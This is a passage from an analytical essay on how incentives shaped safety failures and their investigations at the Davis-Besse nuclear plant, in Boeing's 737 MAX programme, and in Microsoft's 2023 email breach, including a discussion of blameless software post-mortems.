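In 2001, after another American reactor developed dangerous cracks around its nozzles, the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their own nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the plant's next refuelling, citing workers' radiation doses. NIRS (2002), a group critical of nuclear power, reported that the NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant by the deadline. Instead, FirstEnergy moved the refuelling forward from 30 March 2002 to 16 February, and the NRC let the plant run until then. The new date was about halfway between the NRC's deadline and the original refuelling date, which looks more like a bargain than an engineering calculation.

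The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, investigated that decision. According to a finding reproduced in the NRC's reply, staff had considered what an unscheduled shutdown would cost the operator. The Inspector General said this was consistent with one of the agency's performance goals, reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden". ENR, an engineering magazine, summarised the report more strongly, saying that staff had allowed the delay in large part because of those costs. The difference matters because a regulator might reasonably consider costs without letting them decide whether a reactor keeps running.

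The commissioners rejected most of the criticism. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied that one of the five findings was correct in part and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He called the delay "slight". The cavity had been growing for years, so an inspection in December would probably have found it too, and the main effect of waiting was that the reactor ran for about six more weeks with only the liner holding its pressure at the cavity. The staff who agreed to wait did not know about the cavity, so judging them as if they had would be hindsight bias.

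GAO's criticism depends less on hindsight. GAO found that NRC staff had not always followed their guidance and that their risk estimate was flawed. Even that estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted, so the staff must have had some other reason to allow the delay. Cost is an obvious possibility, but so are the radiation doses and the operator's assurances, some of which turned out to be false.

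The NRC's task force had reported three months before the Inspector General. Howell, Hackett and colleagues concluded in *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head* that the damage was preventable. They blamed the NRC, the plant and the wider industry for failing to follow up earlier experience with leaks. They also blamed the NRC for not putting together what it knew about the plant. These conclusions concern information and attention, not costs. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers accepted all but two of the 51 recommendations.

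The NRC then required regular inspections of vulnerable reactor heads, set up a clearing house for reports of problems at other plants, and began looking for signs of a weak safety culture. But GAO records that the NRC disagreed with a recommendation to write guidance on when to shut a plant down, the decision in which costs had allegedly counted for too much.

In 2010, a required inspection found cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse again, this time before they could cause similar damage. This is good evidence for the inspection rule, which works regardless of what managers earn bonuses for.

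### How nuclear plants investigate themselves

Nuclear plants have a routine for investigating their own problems. An employee writes a condition report, control room operators check whether the equipment can still do its job, and managers assign the report to a category that determines how thoroughly the cause is investigated. Serious problems call for a formal root-cause analysis, and some of the methods are designed to examine management. Loehlein's team used one called the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), a branching list of questions such as whether a policy exists in writing and how managers communicated it. The team also used it to examine incentives.

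Under an NRC procedure for plants with several performance problems, inspectors assess the operator's evaluation and inspect for themselves how far the causes extend. At Davis-Besse, they reviewed the management root cause in stages, from the quality of the analysis to whether the remedies were working (NRC, 2004). An operator that identified only a cracked nozzle as the cause would therefore have to justify that conclusion to inspectors.

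The weakness is at the start, because the managers who choose a report's category may be under production pressure themselves. Davis-Besse's staff had written at least 22 reports about acid on the head, the coolers and the filters. Managers put them in low categories, so nobody had to do a root-cause analysis. The plant judged how well the system was working mainly by reports in the higher categories, so it missed these. Staff had also come to believe they had to prove a problem was serious before it could get a high category, much as the shuttle engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

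Other operators provide a further check through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island and gave what Ideastream Public Media (2002) calls "quasi-regulatory authority". After an incident, INPO sends operators a confidential report, partly so that the industry can police itself and avoid tighter federal rules. FENOC asked INPO to bring in people from other utilities halfway through the investigation, to check that the team was looking broadly and deeply enough.

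INPO's report on Davis-Besse warned that putting production ahead of safety could be a wider problem in the industry. The warning was blunter than INPO's 1980s classification of causes, which had no heading for what a manager stood to gain. The public learned of it only because somebody leaked it to the *New York Times*. Confidentiality probably helps operators be frank with one another, but it also stops outsiders from checking how often INPO reaches such conclusions.

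### Which incentives were on record

Some of the incentives at Davis-Besse existed on paper before anyone found the hole. Their effect on decisions is much less certain.

| Incentive | Evidence that it existed before March 2002 | Evidence that it affected a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Senior bonuses that favoured production | The company's pay scheme | The company's investigators found none |
| Goals for low radiation doses | Targets for refuelling stops | Interviews about unfinished jobs, but the plant allowed extra dose to clean the head in 2000 |
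| Restarting on time after refuelling | The refuelling schedule | One cleaning attempt ended partly because the head was due back on the reactor, and partly because workers lacked suitable equipment |
| Fear for the plant's survival | Mostly people's recollections afterwards | Inferred from the change in how staff treated acid |
| The NRC's wish to spare operators unnecessary costs | A stated performance goal | The Inspector General's finding, which the commissioners disputed |

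The plant and the hazard were the same in 1991 and 1996, so the contrast between those years is good evidence that priorities changed, but weaker evidence of why. Over the same decade, the instructions for reporting problems became less explicit and required fewer signatures. An industry analysis had also suggested that cracks would appear at older plants first, which gave staff an honest reason to worry less.

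In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) called this the largest fine ever levied against a nuclear operator. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing that the plant could safely run past 31 December 2001. A jury later convicted two of the three men charged and acquitted the third.

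Those statements come closer to the calculated wrongdoing that Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find. The earlier years of leaving acid on the reactor head look more like what she called the normalisation of deviance. Prosecutors began building their case in August 2002, the same month the company's investigators presented their findings. The investigators had set out to explain why staff missed the corrosion. Loehlein thought they could not determine people's motives, so they were poorly placed to explain why anyone would mislead the regulator.

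## Boeing 737 MAX: a design shaped by a training target

Loehlein's team at Davis-Besse doubted that investigators could judge people's motives. This was easier for the congressional staff who investigated Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, because Boeing employees had written down some of their motives. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The report draws on about two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and from Boeing, airlines and others.

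### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, changed how the aircraft handled. Each aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, while the pilots tried to pull it back up. Most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

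The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. Their success is weak evidence that the other crews should have managed this too, because in a 2012 simulator test one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

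### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulators

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, because he thought Boeing should probably build a completely new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By the end of August 2011 Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that it would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a completely new aircraft.

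Updating the 737 could also save airlines money on training. Boeing wanted pilots who flew the previous model, the 737 NG, to need no more than "Level B" training, which they could do on a computer instead of in a flight simulator. Simulators were scarce, and even in January 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B was a "design objective". In July 2014 Boeing announced that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the matter.

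Boeing also stood to lose money if it missed the training target. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. The Committee's summary says that Boeing would have had to discount each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training, but its chapter on training says that Boeing owed $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably for any reason. Boeing would also have paid for training beyond ten hours if the FAA required that much or insisted on a simulator. At $1 million per aircraft, the total would have been $200 million for Southwest's 200 firm orders, rising to $391 million if the airline used all 191 of its options.

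These sums were large but not decisive for Boeing. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken about 7 or 8 percent of that. By the time the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, 83 customers, including Southwest, had ordered more than 3,600 aircraft. Promising all of them cheap training was probably worth more to Boeing than avoiding the payment to Southwest.

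By early 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Leaving aside the deaths, saving $391 million would justify an added risk of such a loss only if that risk was below about 2 percent. Anyone who believed that pilots would respond within four seconds could easily have thought the risk was far lower. The ten-second test should have made them doubt that assumption, and Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018.

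### From the target to the design

In May 2013 Teal sent senior colleagues a list of risks to the programme, including the possibility that changes connected with MCAS could push training above Level B. Weeks later, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to notes of the meeting, emphasising it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to describe it as an addition to the 737's existing Speed Trim system.

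On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. Although the timing looks suspicious, the plan to play down MCAS was by then nearly three years old, so employees could have been following it without knowing about the redesign.

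Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, said they had taken no part in the Southwest negotiations and knew little about the contract. They also said the training target was about safety. Leverkuhn argued that the NG and the MAX should handle alike because a pilot might fly one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and shouldn't have to keep remembering which was which. This is a reasonable argument for making the aircraft similar, but not for omitting a difference between them from the manual. The 2013 notes also mention cost, certification and training, which makes it harder to accept safety as the whole explanation.

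The contract could still have influenced people who had never read it. An engineer who knew only that the MAX must not need simulator training had a reason to avoid any feature that might require it. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which gives the crew a computed speed to compare with the measured one. Boeing had installed one on its 787, but managers rejected it for the MAX because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing's different choice on the 787 makes this useful evidence, although the 787 was a completely new design and differed in many other ways.

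Boeing also rewarded people for meeting the programme's targets. Teal received restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 for keeping to the schedule. That September the company gave its technical pilots an award, partly for their work on Level B training. The chief technical pilot later boasted in a message that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, but the message shows that he knew how much money the training target was worth to Boeing.

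A franker description of MCAS might not have changed the training. In May 2015 the FAA office responsible for training requirements listed six other systems on the MAX that might call for more training, and thought at least two would need a full simulator. Boeing satisfied the office about all six, and in August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B. The office might have accepted MCAS as well, but it would have had the chance to ask about the redesign and perhaps the ten-second test.

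The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blames a change in Boeing's culture after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Current and former employees said that financial managers gradually gained influence over engineers. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Boeing 737 MAX*, also examine organisational, leadership and cultural breakdowns. A change in culture may well have made the training target harder to question, but the employees' account is difficult to test because they were recalling the old Boeing after two disasters. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, according to research the Committee cites.

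### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, checked designs on the FAA's behalf. Stubblefield (2026), in a case study also called *Boeing 737 Max*, explains that regulators accept such arrangements because an industry's technical knowledge can outpace their own and because they often have limited resources. The arrangement gives the regulator access to people who understand the aircraft, but a representative who delays a design may annoy the managers who decide on promotions.

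In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The survey predates the crashes, so hindsight can't have affected the answers. However, it measured perceptions and was not limited to people working on the MAX, so it cannot show that pressure affected a particular decision about MCAS.

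The Committee found four cases in which representatives on the MAX programme did not pass on important information. One representative had agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In 2016 another raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and false sensor readings, the faults that later caused the crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the Committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. Not all of this broke the rules, so a representative could comply fully and still leave the FAA uninformed. Managers at Davis-Besse had similarly treated compliance as proof of safety.

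In a draft internal FAA survey from 2020, 43 percent of respondents said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns. These answers came after the crashes, so they are weaker evidence of what staff thought when the FAA was certifying the MAX.

After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Because the estimate covered decades, the risk during the few months of work might have looked small. Boeing was still trying to limit training, and in January 2019 it recommended that pilots be required only to read printed material about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA warned that this might not be enough, and nine days later the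 Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

### What the crash investigators found

Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. It listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing, including mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond and the reliance on a single sensor. Others concerned maintenance and the crew. A repair company in Florida had supplied a used sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not detect the error. The photographs a mechanic later provided as evidence of the work showed a different aircraft. After the flight on which the third pilot had helped, the captain did not record that the crew had needed to cut the power to the tail.

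The Indonesian investigators also found that a missing warning had deprived the crew of information. Boeing had intended every MAX to alert the crew if the two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, and Lion Air had not. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found from Boeing's records that the company had known since August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing had planned to wait until 2020 to fix it and had prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety.

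Ethiopia's interim report of March 2020 found that a sensor began giving false readings after a normal take-off and that MCAS then activated four times. Its final report, in December 2022, also concentrated on MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had taken part because the aircraft was American-built, objected that the report included too little about the crew's performance. Both sides had national interests at stake. Ethiopia's government owns the airline that its transport ministry was investigating, and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. These interests are a good reason to compare the two sides' findings, though they don't make either side's findings wrong.

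The crash investigators and the Committee also had different purposes. Under international rules, a crash investigation aims to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and it usually starts from the wreckage, the flight recorders and the maintenance records. The Committee wanted evidence for new laws, so it concentrated on the manufacturer and the regulator, and it could ask Boeing for internal emails. An investigator could see that the pilots' manual left out MCAS, but needed the emails to learn that employees had worried about training when they decided how to describe the system. The Committee paid less attention to the airlines, so someone who read only its report might underestimate how much the faulty repair mattered on the Lion Air flight.

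### Compliance and reform

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. An FAA review drafted between the crashes had reached the same conclusion, though it found some of the assumptions about pilots questionable. The Committee considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months clear evidence that the regulations needed to be fixed.

*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) helps explain how a compliant aircraft could be so dangerous. Rose used CAST, Leveson's method of analysing an accident as a failure of control, to find out why the safety assessment had missed the interactions that led to the crashes. Engineers developed the assessment methods during the twentieth century, and the industry made them formal standards in the 1990s. The methods were not designed to analyse the complicated interactions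 between hardware, software and people on which modern aircraft depend. On the MAX, a false reading could set off MCAS and several confusing warnings at once, and the assessment relied on the pilots to diagnose and correct the problem.

This widens the Committee's explanation, since a manufacturer with no training target could also have missed the danger by following the same standards. But it doesn't explain why Boeing failed to act when its own employees noticed the danger. Rose also points out that government agencies, academics and the people who write the standards knew about the weaknesses before the crashes. An investigator could therefore ask who would have had to pay for better standards, and whether they opposed them.

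Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop it activating repeatedly. In January 2020 it also recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, abandoning the target that had shaped the programme. The FAA made this training compulsory when it allowed the MAX to fly again that November. In December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. It also forbids them to interfere with employees who do certification work delegated by the FAA. These measures address the secrecy around MCAS fairly directly but do less about the incentive behind it, because airlines still prefer aircraft that need little retraining and the delegated employees still work for the manufacturer.

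### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an unused emergency exit. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to allow a repair to nearby rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. There was no record of the opening, so no inspector knew to check the plug.

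The NTSB attributed the accident, in its 2025 report, to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also criticised the FAA for not making sure that Boeing dealt with repeated problems in the same process. These failures did not depend on pilot training or on what Boeing had told the regulator about a design, so the target that shaped MCAS does not explain the missing bolts.

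Production pressure is a more plausible connection. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had described complaints from the same factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Renton, wrote to the 737's general manager that schedule pressure was damaging quality. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop production over such problems. According to his testimony, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production.

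Pierson's warning came more than five years before the door plug failed, so it is good evidence that the hazard was foreseeable, but weaker evidence that the same schedule pressure caused the failure. By then, Boeing had halted MAX production for several months in 2020, and the pandemic had changed the workforce. The NTSB's statement of probable cause concerned training, guidance and oversight, and did not mention the schedule. An investigator would need evidence of a link, such as factory logs showing that workers skipped removal records more often when aircraft were running late.

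Part of the difficulty may be that the 2018 and 2019 crashes were so alike. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and incidents at US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents, though mainly among specialist airlines. The paper suggests that varied causes make people search more deeply instead of settling for a simple answer such as pilot error. Boeing is a manufacturer, so the result may not apply to it. But two crashes involving the same software drew attention to certification and pilot training, and much less to the factory's record-keeping.

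The response to the door plug failure dealt with production more directly. The FAA barred Boeing from increasing MAX output until the agency was satisfied with its quality control, which left the company less to gain by hurrying. In March 2024 Boeing also announced that employees' annual bonuses would depend more on safety and quality. How well this works will depend on what Boeing measures, because a bonus for fewer recorded defects could discourage workers from recording them.

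## Microsoft's 2023 email breach and the blameless review in software

A Boeing worker might leave a defect unrecorded to protect a bonus, but people also hide mistakes because they fear punishment. Many software companies try to remove that fear with blameless reviews, in which reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and nobody is punished for what they disclose. These reviews are good at getting engineers to talk, but reviewers seldom ask much about executives. After intruders read American officials' email in 2023, a government board examined Microsoft's management as well as its software.

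### How a blameless review works

When an online service fails, engineers get it running again first and review the failure afterwards. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), lists common triggers for a review, including any data loss, an outage that lasts too long, and a fault that the monitoring missed. The people involved write down what happened and when, what harm it did, what caused it, and which repairs should follow. Senior engineers then check the draft, partly to see whether it examines the cause deeply enough, and the company shares it widely.

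John Allspaw, who worked at the online marketplace Etsy, described the company's blameless reviews in a 2012 post that he later republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who contributed to an accident explain what they did, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argues that punishing engineers gives them an incentive to leave out details. Managers then know less about how people really work, and faults stay hidden until they cause another accident.

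Google tries to reward disclosure instead. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had reversed the release at once, and he received two small bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience that included the founders. It would be harder to applaud someone whose mistake had lasted four days. Google claims that a truly blameless culture makes its systems more reliable, but offers no comparison with companies that punish people.

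### Why reviews seldom reach executives

*Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* examined the templates that technology companies use for these reviews. The most common elements were a summary, a timeline and a list of repairs, while broad findings about the organisation were among the rarest. It also cites a survey in which 91 percent of respondents considered recording repairs the main purpose of the review. A team usually can't change its own deadline or hire more staff, so if it has to end the review with a list of repairs, it will tend to pick problems it can fix.

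Pressure from executives can make this worse. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, Chris Evans, co-founder of a company that sells incident-response software, warns of "blameless buck-passing", in which executives demand that a failure never happen again and each team politely shifts the implied blame elsewhere.

Google's definition of blamelessness also favours explanations based on missing or wrong information, because investigators are to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This suits the case of an engineer who misread a graph, but not that of the payroll company's head of product. She knew about the skipped test and would have lost her bonus by waiting, so more information might not have changed her decision.

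But a promise not to punish anyone doesn't stop reviewers from asking about management. They can report that someone would have lost a bonus by delaying a release without calling that person greedy. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who lists three beliefs that lead people into accidents. One is that the result they want is well worth the risk, so reviewers can ask who would benefit from that result. Laura Maguire, a researcher quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, wants reviewers to ask whether a team has enough people to do its job without burning out. An article from USENIX, a computing association, recommends collecting accounts from people at different levels of the organisation and asking whether they had to trade one goal against another.

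*Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* reports a three-month study of 12 engineers at one high-performing company, where incident reviews recorded the pressures and incentives teams had faced. In one case, a customer support team in another state was receiving many security problems but had no way to contact the security engineers. The company put the two groups in touch and arranged training. This finding was organisational, but it was easy to accept because nobody had to give up a bonus or delay a release.

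### Google's use of STAMP

Google has also tried Leveson's STAMP methods. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain that the company's post-mortems often describe a bug combining with a missing limit to take servers offline. Engineers who think of an outage as a chain of events look for a link to break, and may miss the conditions that could cause the same trouble elsewhere.

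Their example is a 2021 outage at Google. The company had a program that reduced the computing quota of any internal service that wasn't using its full allowance. The program received a figure that was far too low for one critical service, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. As a precaution, it waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could object. But it sent no notice of the cut, so nobody objected, and the service failed. The program was working as its designers intended, and Google could have prevented the outage at any time during those weeks.

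Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA, a version of the method for finding hazards in advance, has found hundreds of possible failures in Google's systems, with each analysis taking a few weeks of an engineer's time. This is more impressive than the quota example, which is easy to explain afterwards, though some of the failures might never have happened.

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) compares an ordinary Google review with a CAST analysis of the same incident. Google Maps had imported US census data that gave cities the wrong names in six states. The staff who checked the data had sampled only some of the states, and their tools didn't test for wrong names. The ordinary review identified the sampling and the tools as root causes and recommended improving them. The CAST analysis also examined the programme managers who approved the import. They had assumed that the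 data would be equally good in every state, and past reviews had given them only cursory feedback about unmet import policies. When users complained, engineers reversed the import automatically while others corrected names by hand, and the two sets of fixes conflicted because nobody was clearly responsible.

Barroso calls the first kind of review "technical only". CAST goes further up the organisation here, but it explains the managers' decisions by what they believed and leaves out what they gained from importing the data promptly. No executive appears in the control structure, so the analysis couldn't show whether staffing or a deadline had affected the checks. Walsh and Schulker's analysis of the hospital risk score had the same gap.

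It isn't clear how widely Google uses these methods. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the company has adopted STAMP, but Google says on its own page about the subject that it is "exploring" the model. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus taught STPA at an MIT workshop in March 2026 (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*), and two of the three work at Google, so the company's interest has continued.

### The stolen key

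Blameless reviews rarely become inquiries like the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a group of federal officials and private experts under the US Department of Homeland Security. It investigated how a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with more than 500 individual accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

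When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that shows who they are. Microsoft signs the token with a secret key, and the mail system checks the signature. The intruders had a copy of a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in the checking software made it work for organisations' accounts too, so the intruders could open almost any mailbox on the service.

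Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021 the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert to warn staff that the keys were getting old. An ordinary outage review, which asks how to prevent a repeat, could easily have recommended that Microsoft stop replacing the keys. Customers notice an outage immediately, whereas an old key does no visible harm until somebody steals it.

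The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so it couldn't trace what the intruders had done. After the discovery, Microsoft switched on the extra logging for victims, but it couldn't supply past records that it hadn't collected.

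The clearest financial incentive in the case came from the premium licence, through which Microsoft charged customers extra for information they needed to detect a failure in Microsoft's own security. The price list was public before the breach, so the incentive was visible without hindsight. The licence explains why so few victims could detect or investigate the intrusion, but it doesn't explain how the intruders got the key.

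### What the Board concluded about priorities

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have occurred. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. Without the flaw in the checking software, the intruders could not have used the key to enter government accounts. Microsoft could also have looked for tokens that its own system hadn't issued.

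These arguments are convincing about the key that the intruders used. But Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still couldn't tell the Board how or when the intruders obtained it. If they had lasting access to wherever Microsoft kept its keys, they might have stolen a newer one. The flaw in the checking software is a safer basis for calling the breach of government accounts preventable, because fixing it would have protected those accounts whichever consumer key the intruders had.

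The Board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and wrote that a series of decisions indicated the company gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. In one of them, Microsoft stopped replacing keys and did not hurry to automate the process. It had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network, and the same group used that laptop to get in during 2021. In January 2024, while the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government had linked to Russian intelligence, had read Microsoft executives' email.

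The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company published a post-mortem saying the intruders had most probably found the key in a file saved when a system crashed. Soon afterwards it realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but didn't correct the post until the following March, after repeated questions. Microsoft had called the errors "not material". Customers who believed the post would have thought Microsoft had found the weakness and fixed it.

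The Cyber Safety Review Board's report gives less evidence of why security had low priority. It contains no figures for security spending or staffing, and no account of how Microsoft paid its managers. The congressional staff who investigated Boeing had contracts, awards and internal messages, whereas the Board mostly inferred Microsoft's priorities from what the company had left undone. The Board also contrasted those priorities with a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features, and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from this. The email is evidence of what Gates wanted, but not of whether employees ever worked that way.

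Four of the report's 25 recommendations deal most directly with priorities:

- Microsoft's chief executive and directors should publish a plan for security reform, with dates, and hold leaders at every level accountable for it.
- Microsoft should consider giving new features lower priority until security has improved substantially.
- All cloud providers should create internal incentives for security and make it a requirement of design.
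- Providers should stop charging extra for basic security logs.

The Board asked Microsoft only to "consider" delaying features, although this would probably have affected incentives the most, since security teams would no longer have had to compete with new products for engineers.

### The comparison with other cloud providers

The Cyber Safety Review Board also asked other large cloud providers how they protected their identity systems. Google recorded many of its tokens in a database so it could reject any it hadn't issued. It also automated key replacement where possible. Amazon used credentials that could authorise only one specific action. Oracle gave each customer a separate pair of keys. At least one major provider already used each of the technical protections the Board recommended.

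Few investigators have a comparison like this. Google, Amazon and Oracle also had to release new features and compete for customers. If competition alone had prevented companies from adopting these protections, none of them would have had them. The difference must come from something more specific to Microsoft, possibly including what it rewarded.

Experience and the age of their systems may also explain why the companies' protections differed. A 2009 attack on Google was among those that prompted the other providers to rebuild their systems, so Google may have learned from it. Microsoft's consumer identity system was more than 20 years old, and replacing it may have been harder than designing a newer one well. The Board learned about the rivals' protections largely from briefings by the rivals, which had a commercial reason to look better than Microsoft. To connect the missing protections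 to incentives, an investigator would still need to know how each company paid its managers and divided its engineers between security and features.

GAO's warning about sole suppliers may also apply to Microsoft, because a customer whose staff all depend on its products can't easily leave. An investigator could test this by checking how many customers left after earlier breaches.

### An earlier warning

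ProPublica's *The Big Story* (2024) describes a much more specific allegation about incentives. Andrew Harris, then a Microsoft engineer, said that in 2016 he found a flaw in a product that helped people log in to their employers' systems. According to ProPublica, he repeatedly tried to persuade the company to fix it. Harris left in August 2020. Within months, American officials confirmed that Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies in the SolarWinds attack, and the hackers had used the flaw he described.

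Harris said Microsoft ignored him because it feared losing government business. According to CPO Magazine, he said the company was preparing a major bid for federal cloud computing work, and a product leader told him that acknowledging the flaw would damage customers' confidence. If this is accurate, investigators can identify a decision, an incentive for it, and a person who knew about both.

The account of the product leader's motives comes from a former employee, who gave it after the attack, when the warning looked much more important. ProPublica also reports that Harris oversaw a fix for the New York Police Department before he left, which suggests that he took the danger seriously at the time. Emails about the federal bid would be the best test of the rest of the account. Microsoft replied that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched the industry consensus.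 In 2021 its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service.

Harris's account can't explain the 2023 breach, because the SolarWinds attackers were Russian and used a different flaw. It could support the Board's view that Microsoft had long given security too little priority. But the Board never investigated SolarWinds (*On the CSRB's Non-Investigation of the SolarWinds Attack*, Schneier on Security, 2024), so it never tested a claim like his against Microsoft's records.

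### Paying executives for security

Microsoft did not dispute the Board's findings about 2023. In testimony prepared for Congress in June 2024, reported in WFDD's *Whistleblower tells ProPublica about Microsoft's cybersecurity lapses*, Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The company had announced in May that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. Smith told Congress that from July, one third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on security. Every employee's regular performance review would also cover security.

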